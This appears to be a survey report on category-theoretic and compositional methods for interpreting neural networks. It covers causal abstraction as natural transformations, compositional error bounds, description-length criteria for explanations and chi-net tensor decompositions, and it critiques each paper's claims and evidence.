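Most of this work reformulates existing definitions of causal abstraction, which is useful because the field has not agreed on one. It shows that the older definitions differ largely in which queries they include. It also extends to models that ordinary causal abstraction does not cover. Lorenz and Tull define abstractions from quantum circuits to classical causal models, which could help to explain circuits like those that DisCoCirc uses for stories. The usual interventions don't carry over directly because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Their examples are still sketches, including a hypothetical circuit that uses the weather and the type of road to predict where a photograph was taken.

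### Matching each mechanism

A constructive abstraction compares the answers to whole queries. Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger notion, mechanism-level abstraction, in which every high-level mechanism m has to match some piece π(m) of the network's diagram:

τ∘π(m) = m∘τ.

The pieces must also fit together into the network's diagrams for the queries. The example has two mechanisms to check. For S, the network computes 2(a + b), which τ maps to a + b. For the output, the network computes h/2 + c, which equals τ(h) + c.

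These two equations guarantee agreement under every intervention, because if the naturality condition holds for each box, it also holds for any diagram built from the boxes. This can save a lot of checking, since an algorithm with n variables besides its inputs has 2ⁿ sets of variables on which one could intervene, but only n mechanisms. With 20 variables, there are about a million sets and 20 mechanisms. Each equation still has to hold for every possible value, which is a lot to check in a large network.

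Lorenz and Tull's main theorem identifies which constructive abstractions also work at the mechanism level. The machinery for a high-level variable X consists of the neurons that represent X and all the neurons reached by tracing the network's arrows backward from them, stopping before any neuron that represents a parent of X. In a deterministic model, such as an ordinary neural network, a constructive abstraction works at the mechanism level if and only if no variable's machinery includes neurons that represent another variable.

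An abstraction can fail this condition and still answer every query correctly. Suppose the algorithm has no arrow from X to Y, but one of the neurons assigned to Y copies X, and τ ignores that neuron. The algorithm and the network give the same results under every intervention. But no piece of the network can compute all of Y's neurons without using X, so no piece matches the algorithm's mechanism for Y.

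If mechanisms can be random, the machinery for different variables must not overlap at all. Suppose a random neuron Z feeds into both X and Y. The network runs Z once and uses the same result for both. Matching X and Y separately puts a box for Z into each piece, so the combined diagram runs Z twice and can get two different results.

This theorem provides a new guarantee, and one can state it without category theory because its condition is about paths in a graph. But the idea of matching individual mechanisms came from asking what naturality would mean for single boxes. Lorenz and Tull don't know how many abstractions of practical interest satisfy the condition, though they note that Beckers and Halpern's main examples do, including the one about voters.

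### A gap in an earlier definition

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, had independently defined causal abstractions as natural transformations. In their main theorem, they claim that this definition is equivalent to an ordinary one for probabilistic causal models, which requires the two models to agree under interventions. The proof relies on the claim that, for any two sets of variables, exactly one diagram leads from the first to the second without using any box more than once.

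Lorenz and Tull give a counterexample with two variables, X and Y, and an arrow from X to Y. One diagram feeds the given value of X into the mechanism for Y. Another discards the given value, generates a new one with X's mechanism, and feeds that into the mechanism for Y. Both diagrams lead from X to Y and use each box at most once, but only the first represents an intervention on X.

Allowing only the diagrams that represent interventions repairs the definition, which then becomes almost exactly mechanism-level abstraction for models that include chance. It therefore leaves out some constructive abstractions, so the claimed equivalence fails. Englberger and Dhami also extend a 2023 result by Tara Anand and colleagues on when causal reasoning in a simplified graph remains valid in the original graph. Their proof of the extension relies on the same claim about unique diagrams, so it also needs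 rechecking.

Englberger and Dhami also discuss superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than a layer has dimensions. Three concepts stored as directions in a plane can't all be at right angles, so changing one disturbs others. Researchers often train sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer as a larger set of features with only a few active at a time. Englberger and Dhami describe this training as a search for a natural transformation, but they don't derive a new training method from the description or report any experiments.

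### Error bounds for chains of abstractions

A simple algorithm will rarely match a trained network exactly. Researchers may also simplify in stages, for example from a network to a smaller circuit and then to an algorithm. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) wanted the total error to be at most the sum of the errors at each stage.

Under some standard measures, the error of two simplifications together can exceed the sum of their separate errors. In one of Rischel and Weichwald's examples, two air conditioners with settings from 1 to 100 affect the temperature of a room, which also runs from 1 to 100. The first simplification removes the effect of one air conditioner, and the second removes the effect of the other. With both set to 100, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, is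 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two together, far more than the sum of 0.61. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above 1, and the final model gives 0.01%. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the gap between the combined error and the sum can be arbitrarily large, however small the error of each step.

They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. If a fair coin flip determines which of two distributions a sample is drawn from, the divergence is the average number of bits of information the sample gives about the result of the flip. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same value. The distance d is the largest value of the divergence's square root over all inputs.

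A transformation f from a low-level model to a high-level one includes a map m that translates measurements upward and a map i that translates interventions downward. The map i can be random, because a high-level intervention may have several low-level versions with different probabilities. The error is

error(f) = max over S of d(H_S, m∘L_S∘i),

where S ranges over the sets of high-level variables, and H_S and L_S are the effects of intervening on S and on the matching low-level variables. If g is a second transformation that simplifies the model further, then

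error(g∘f) ≤ error(f) + error(g).

In the air conditioner example, the two errors are 0.20 and 0.22, and the error of the whole chain is 0.37, below the limit of 0.42.

The proof of this guarantee needs little category theory. It uses the triangle inequality and the fact that further processing can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. The categorical approach mainly contributed the requirement that errors compose, which rules out measures like the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

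The bound is also less informative for neural networks than for air conditioners. The distance can never exceed 1, so ten steps with errors of 0.1 give a bound of 1, which is trivially true. If the network, the algorithm and the translations are all deterministic, the error can only be 0 or 1, because disagreement on even one input gives the maximum error. Rischel and Weichwald allow other distances, including ones that count a nearly correct output as a small error, provided the translations never increase distances. Lorenz and Tull require exact agreement in their definitions and leave approximate versions to future work.

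### How much the encoding can do

All of these tests require choosing an encoding that links the network to the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this choice can make the test meaningless. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the encoding can be arbitrarily complex.

Even with a simple encoding, a network can pass the test for an intermediate step that its hidden layer doesn't compute. One example is a network whose hidden layer only copies the inputs a, b and c, and whose output neuron adds all three at once. To test the claim that it computes S = a + b first, we assign the first two hidden neurons to S and let τ add them. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, replacing these neurons' values with 4 and 0 gives 7, as the algorithm predicts for S = 4. The claim that the network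 computes T = b + c first also passes, with τ adding the second and third neurons. Replacing their values with zeros gives 1, as the algorithm predicts for T = 0. Both claims pass because τ does the addition that they attribute to the hidden layer.

Roughly, if a layer still distinguishes all the inputs, a more complex encoding can recover the input, run the algorithm on it, and label the results as the layer's contents. After an intervention, it can translate the changed values back into some state of the layer that produces the required output. The match then reflects what the encoding computes and is little evidence about the network.

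Most interpretability researchers limit the encoding to linear functions because they hypothesize that networks store concepts as directions. Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Without the restriction, they see no principled way to balance an encoding's complexity against its accuracy. Even with it, more than one encoding can remain, since both encodings for the copying network are linear.

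The categorical definitions don't solve this problem, because none of their conditions limits how complex an encoding can be. They require translations to be deterministic, natural and able to reach every high-level value, and any re-encoding to be invertible and to leave a valid causal model. Lorenz and Tull's theorem restricts which neurons may represent which variables, but both descriptions of the copying network pass even the strictest version of its condition. Sutter and colleagues' result means that causal abstraction needs a further assumption about how networks store information, although Lorenz and Tull write that it can provide a "gold standard" of interpretability. One could build such an assumption into the categorical framework by allowing only certain arrows as encodings, though the definition of a natural transformation doesn't determine which ones. One could also penalise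 explanations with long descriptions.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have applied causal abstraction to a trained language model, but not in its categorical form. In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues studied how Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters, determines whether a price lies between two limits. They found that Alpaca behaved like an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit. Their encodings were linear maps, specifically rotations of the model's activations.

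Lorenz and Tull, Englberger and Dhami, and Rischel and Weichwald illustrate their theories with small constructed examples and don't test a trained language model. Lorenz and Tull's framework can describe experiments like the one on Alpaca but doesn't change their results. The mechanism-level condition would add a new test of whether the algorithms researchers have already found in language models also match mechanism by mechanism.

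## Explaining a network by rewriting its diagram

Causal abstraction tests a proposed algorithm against a network, so someone must propose the algorithm first. Another approach starts from the network's string diagram and rewrites it until people can understand its parts. This requires a definition of an understandable diagram and a way to tell whether a rewrite is an improvement.

### Meanings for wires and boxes

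Tull and colleagues define an interpretation as a map from the parts of a compositional model to terms that people understand. An abstract interpretation names wires and boxes, and a concrete one gives meanings to particular values. One of their example models predicts how slippery the ground outside a house will be. The abstract interpretation names one wire "sprinkler", and the concrete interpretation assigns "on" to a value of 1 on that wire and "off" to a value of 0. Tull and colleagues call a model compositionally interpretable if every wire and box has a name.

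| Model | Parts with a clear meaning | Compositionally interpretable? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Inputs and weights | Yes |
| Decision tree | Conditions such as "age under 20" | Yes |
| Causal model | Variables and mechanisms | Yes |
| Sentence circuit (DisCoCirc) | Characters and words | Yes |
| Ordinary neural network or transformer | Usually only the inputs and outputs | No |

Size doesn't matter in this definition, so a decision tree with a million branches still qualifies, although its users might need software to trace a decision. Tull and colleagues consider causal models more useful than linear ones, because people can recombine a causal model's parts to answer new questions, such as what would happen if someone turned the sprinkler off. They doubt that researchers will be able to name all the parts of an already trained network, since nothing forces a network to use human concepts.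 For high-stakes decisions, they recommend building an interpretable model from the start.

An interpreted diagram can explain an output in several ways. If no path leads from an input to an output, the input cannot affect that output. One can also replace a box and observe the effect. For example, changing "hired" to "fired" in a story should change the answer to "Is Bob employed?"

The strongest kind is a rewrite explanation, which is a proof made of equations between interpreted diagrams. For example, a story places Bob in the kitchen and adds that Alice follows him, and the question is where Alice is. If "follows" always puts one character in the other's location, and "where is" always returns a character's location, the diagram can be rewritten step by step into the answer "kitchen". The proof guarantees what the model will answer for every story of this form, but not that the model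 is right about the world.

The equations have to be about the model's internal parts. Suppose a lender's model classifies employed homeowners as reliable and approves loans for applicants described as reliable. It will also approve loans for employed homeowners if the inputs "employed homeowner" and "reliable" put it in the same internal state. Otherwise it may not, because it may process questions about reliability and questions about loans differently. Tull and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown rewrite explanations working in practice, except in models that were already transparent.

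### Measuring an explanation in bits

Gauderis and colleagues adapt these ideas to trained networks, where most parts have no names. They consider two ways to explain a box f, one from its place in the diagram and one from the function ⟦f⟧ that it computes. The two explanations must agree:

I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧),

where I_S explains structure and I_C explains behaviour. If someone labels a box "dog detector" because of its position, examining what it computes must lead to the same label.

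Labelling every box "a mathematical function" would meet this condition, so Gauderis and colleagues also require compositional faithfulness. Someone with only a box's explanation must be able to reconstruct its function to within a tolerance ε. They argue that reconstructing every part necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if ε is zero, but otherwise small errors can grow. In a chain of ten boxes that each double their input, an error of 0.01 in every box adds up to 10.23 at the end.

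Among faithful explanations, they prefer the shortest. The compositional description length of an explanation is the sum of

- the bits needed to describe the wiring
- the bits needed to describe the function in each box
- the bits needed to describe how to interpret those functions.

The first two items make up the representation complexity, which a computer can calculate once someone has chosen a code. The last item is the interpretation complexity, which depends on the person. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the shortest description of the explanation is never longer than the sum of these two complexities, because the wiring, the functions and the method of interpretation are enough to produce the explanation.

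A compressive refinement rewrites the boxes as diagrams of simpler parts without changing what they compute or increasing the representation complexity. By the parsimony criterion, this improves the total only if the saving in representation complexity is at least as large as any increase in interpretation complexity.

For example, a layer with four inputs and four outputs has a 4 by 4 weight matrix, which takes 128 bits at 8 bits an entry. Suppose the first two outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs. The layer is then two separate 2 by 2 blocks, which take 64 bits. If the extra wiring takes 10 bits, the total is 74 bits, 54 fewer than the original. The rewrite is worthwhile if the two blocks together are at most 54 bits harder to interpret than the original matrix.

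Gauderis and colleagues work through a larger example in their appendix, a linear model that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input features. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

| Diagram | Wiring | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Separate outputs for animal and colour, both using a shared intermediate step | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
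| The same, but colour no longer uses the shared step | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

### Whether shorter means clearer

The parsimony criterion follows from the definition by simple algebra, since a sum of two terms falls exactly when one term falls by more than the other rises. But nobody knows how to measure the 54 bits on the human side.

Gauderis and colleagues respond by choosing the code carefully. They call a code comonotonic if any decomposition whose description is at least as short as another's is also at least as easy for people to interpret. With such a code, every compressive refinement meets the criterion. In the 4 by 4 example, the fall from 128 bits to 74 would itself imply that the two blocks are no harder to understand than the whole.

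But this is circular, because to know that a code is comonotonic, one must already know which decompositions people find easier. Gauderis and colleagues suggest favouring sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical parts, and connect this with a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. As they say, none of their formal results depends on the conjecture, but the practical value of the code does depend on something like it. They also state that the code in their appendix is not comonotonic, so the claim that the last diagram is easier to explain depends on their judgement that separating animal from colour makes nothing harder to interpret.

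The same example shows how a short description can hide a mechanism. Once colour stops using the shared step, only the animal output depends on it. Because the model is linear, one can merge that step and the animal output into a single 2 × 32 matrix. This cuts the total from 1,744 bits to 1,136, a much larger reduction than the refinement achieved. However, the merged diagram no longer contains the four intermediate numbers that the original model computes. Minimising length alone would therefore remove a step that a mechanistic explanation is supposed to describe.

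Another problem is what the theorem bounds. The proof assumes that the explanations of structure and behaviour agree for whole diagrams, so the explanation of a diagram depends only on the function it computes. An exact refinement changes neither that function nor the explanation, and only lowers the upper bound. The framework makes more sense if the aim is to shorten the route to the explanation, with its parts and wiring, which the compositional description length measures.

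Finally, the diagram might be too large to use. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that any efficiently computable function can be split into a manageable number of parts, each with only a few inputs. A computer chip can be split this way into simple logic gates, but a diagram of a million gates explains very little. The theorem also doesn't show how to find a good decomposition.

### Existing methods as kinds of rewriting

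Gauderis and colleagues classify existing interpretability methods by how closely the rewritten diagram must follow the original.

| Example | What must match | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of the input | Nothing, since there is no new diagram | The mechanism |
| Studies of individual attention heads | The original diagram, which stays the same | Functions that cross or lie inside the boundaries between heads |
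| Transcoders, which replace a component with a wider one that has few active features | Each component separately | Patterns that span several components |
| Attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to an output | Only the behaviour of the whole network | Which original component does what |
| Transformers trained with most weights at zero | Nothing, since the network is new | How any existing network works |

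This reformulation is useful because it makes a trade-off clear. Freer rewriting can reveal simpler parts, but makes them harder to connect to the original network. It doesn't show which method gives the best explanations, and the paper and its appendices contain no experiments.

### Evidence from tensor networks

The nearest experimental evidence comes from earlier work by three of the same researchers. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) introduces the χ-net, a network that is easier to rewrite. Each layer makes two copies of its input x, multiplies one by a matrix A and the other by a matrix B, and multiplies the results entry by entry. If a row of A selects x₁ and the same row of B selects x₂, the corresponding entry of the output is x₁x₂. The input also includes a constant 1, so if B selects that instead, the entry is x₁.

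Copying is the only non-linear step in these layers. One can therefore unfold the network into a tree of linear maps and simplify it with linear algebra across several layers at once, which ordinary activation functions prevent. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Starting from the input, split each layer into a matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1 and a remainder, and move the remainder into the next layer.
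2. At each stage, find the directions that matter most to the network as a whole.
3. Remove the directions that matter least.

The first two steps don't change what the network computes. For the third, Dooms and colleagues bound the error in the unfolded network, but not the loss of accuracy.

They tested the method on SVHN, a dataset of photographs of house numbers. A three-layer model reached about 85% accuracy, and removing about 70% of its dimensions did not lower its accuracy. A standard method that analyses each layer by itself suggested that the model used between 83 and 229 dimensions at each stage. The new algorithm, which takes the other layers into account, reduced this to between 2 and 13. It also showed that the early layers were almost linear and mostly added up simple patterns, such as edges and rough digits.

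These patterns helped explain individual answers. In one image, a 3 looked rather like a 9. The largest single contribution came from a pattern for 9, but many small negative contributions reduced the score for 9, and the model answered 3. The explanation is faithful, but the many small contributions make it longer than one would like.

Dooms and colleagues claim in their abstract that χ-nets match the accuracy of ordinary networks, but ordinary networks scored 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points higher at all four depths tested. The models were also small. Memory use grows with the cube of the layer's width, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions would need to store tens of billions of numbers. They did not measure description lengths or ask people to use the explanations, so the experiment supports rewriting as a technique but doesn't test the parsimony criterion.

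The algorithm is new, but it adapts a decomposition for tree-shaped tensor networks that mathematicians published in 2009 and 2010. The layers have other origins too. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023), Lee Sharkey says discussions with Trenton Bricken prompted him to look for layers that higher-order tensors could describe. In *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and Rigg then extracted patterns from single bilinear layers in image classifiers and small language models. String diagrams made it easier to see how to extend the analysis through several layers, but someone who knew the work on tensor networks could plausibly have done the same.

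### A definition based on symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, propose a stricter definition. They call a model interpretable to a particular person if it meets four conditions:

- Inference equivariance: translating the input into the person's terms and then predicting gives the same result as running the model and then translating its output.
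- Information invariance: the model can discard irrelevant detail without losing information about the answer.
- Concept-closure invariance: translation preserves meaning, so "black" may become "noir" but not "un".
- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class that the person can reason about.

The other three conditions address weaknesses in the first. Even for black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, too many to check, so the model needs a smaller summary of its input. A translation could also be misleading, and a person might predict the model's answers without understanding how it reaches them.

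One of their examples is a model based on "exclusive or". A student who can reason only about weighted sums cannot reproduce the model, so it is not interpretable to them. A researcher who can also use the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) can reproduce it, just as the two-layer network at the start of this report does.

This definition rules out some models that Tull and colleagues accept. A decision tree that tests individual pixels, for example, fails because pixels are not the concepts people use to recognise objects. Barbiero and colleagues also reject sparse autoencoders, on the grounds that the class of functions they can learn has no well-defined structure. Gauderis and colleagues reply that such strict conditions are hard to apply to existing networks. They prefer a scale on which a network can be more or less interpretable.

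Barbiero and colleagues argue that their conditions make interpretability testable, but they take the set of models a person can reason about as given, and the main text of their position paper reports no experiments. Both definitions depend on how people understand models, which neither group measures. Gauderis and colleagues need to know this to choose a code, and Barbiero and colleagues to choose a class of models. Researchers could test either proposal by giving people different explanations of the same network and seeing which ones help them predict its behaviour.

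### Why people draw string diagrams

All of this work assumes that string diagrams are a good format for explanations. In *The Plan*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) asks why they should be. He studies natural abstractions, which are summaries of a physical system that very different minds would all find useful. The temperature of a gas is an example, because collisions between molecules quickly destroy most of the more detailed information. Wentworth observes that nearly every technical diagram, from electronic circuits to dependency graphs, is a string diagram. His next research problems include whether this format can express every natural high-level description, and whether anyone can prove that it can.

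One commenter suggested that the reason is that people can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. No textbook has a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need too many arrows. The program that simulates the molecules does have a simple diagram, so textbooks explain the program instead. Another commenter replied that rules of thumb might explain a larger difference, such as why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −108°C. Someone else argued that string diagrams are the minimal way to show both how information moves through time and which causes act separately.

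The reason string diagrams are so common matters for interpretability. If they are common because the world has separable parts, a network trained on the world may have learned those parts, and we have a good chance of finding a small diagram inside it. But if people draw them only because they can't follow anything more complicated, their success elsewhere is much weaker evidence that they can explain neural networks. The methanol example suggests a middle position, in which a short diagram can explain the broad behaviour but not every detail. The exchange produced no proof or experiment to decide between these views.

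Wentworth also mentions commutative diagrams, in which different paths give the same result. He writes that such diagrams, applied to neural networks, have "surprising approximate solutions", including sparse activations, but he doesn't develop the point in the post.

### Influence on interpretability research

The leading interpretability methods owe little to category theory. Sparse autoencoders come from dictionary learning, an older technique that represents data as combinations of a few patterns. Parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler components, came from mechanistic interpretability itself. The idea of judging explanations by their length also predates the 2026 framework. Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Sharkey applied it to sparse autoencoders in 2024, and Dan Braun and colleagues used it for parameter decomposition in 2025. Ayonrinde is also an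 author of the 2026 framework, which puts these ideas into categorical terms.

According to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), a 2024 paper by Taylor used Roger Penrose's tensor diagrams, a forerunner of modern string diagrams, to analyse induction heads in trained transformers. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Taylor made existing informal flowcharts more precise, so the contribution was mainly notation.

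There is no public evidence that a leading AI laboratory uses compositional interpretability. Tull and colleagues worked at Quantinuum, a quantum computing company. Gauderis and colleagues presented their paper at an ICML 2026 workshop. Apart from Ayonrinde, who was at the UK AI Security Institute, they worked independently or at a university in Brussels. They leave automated compressive refinement to future work and suggest using tensor networks for it.
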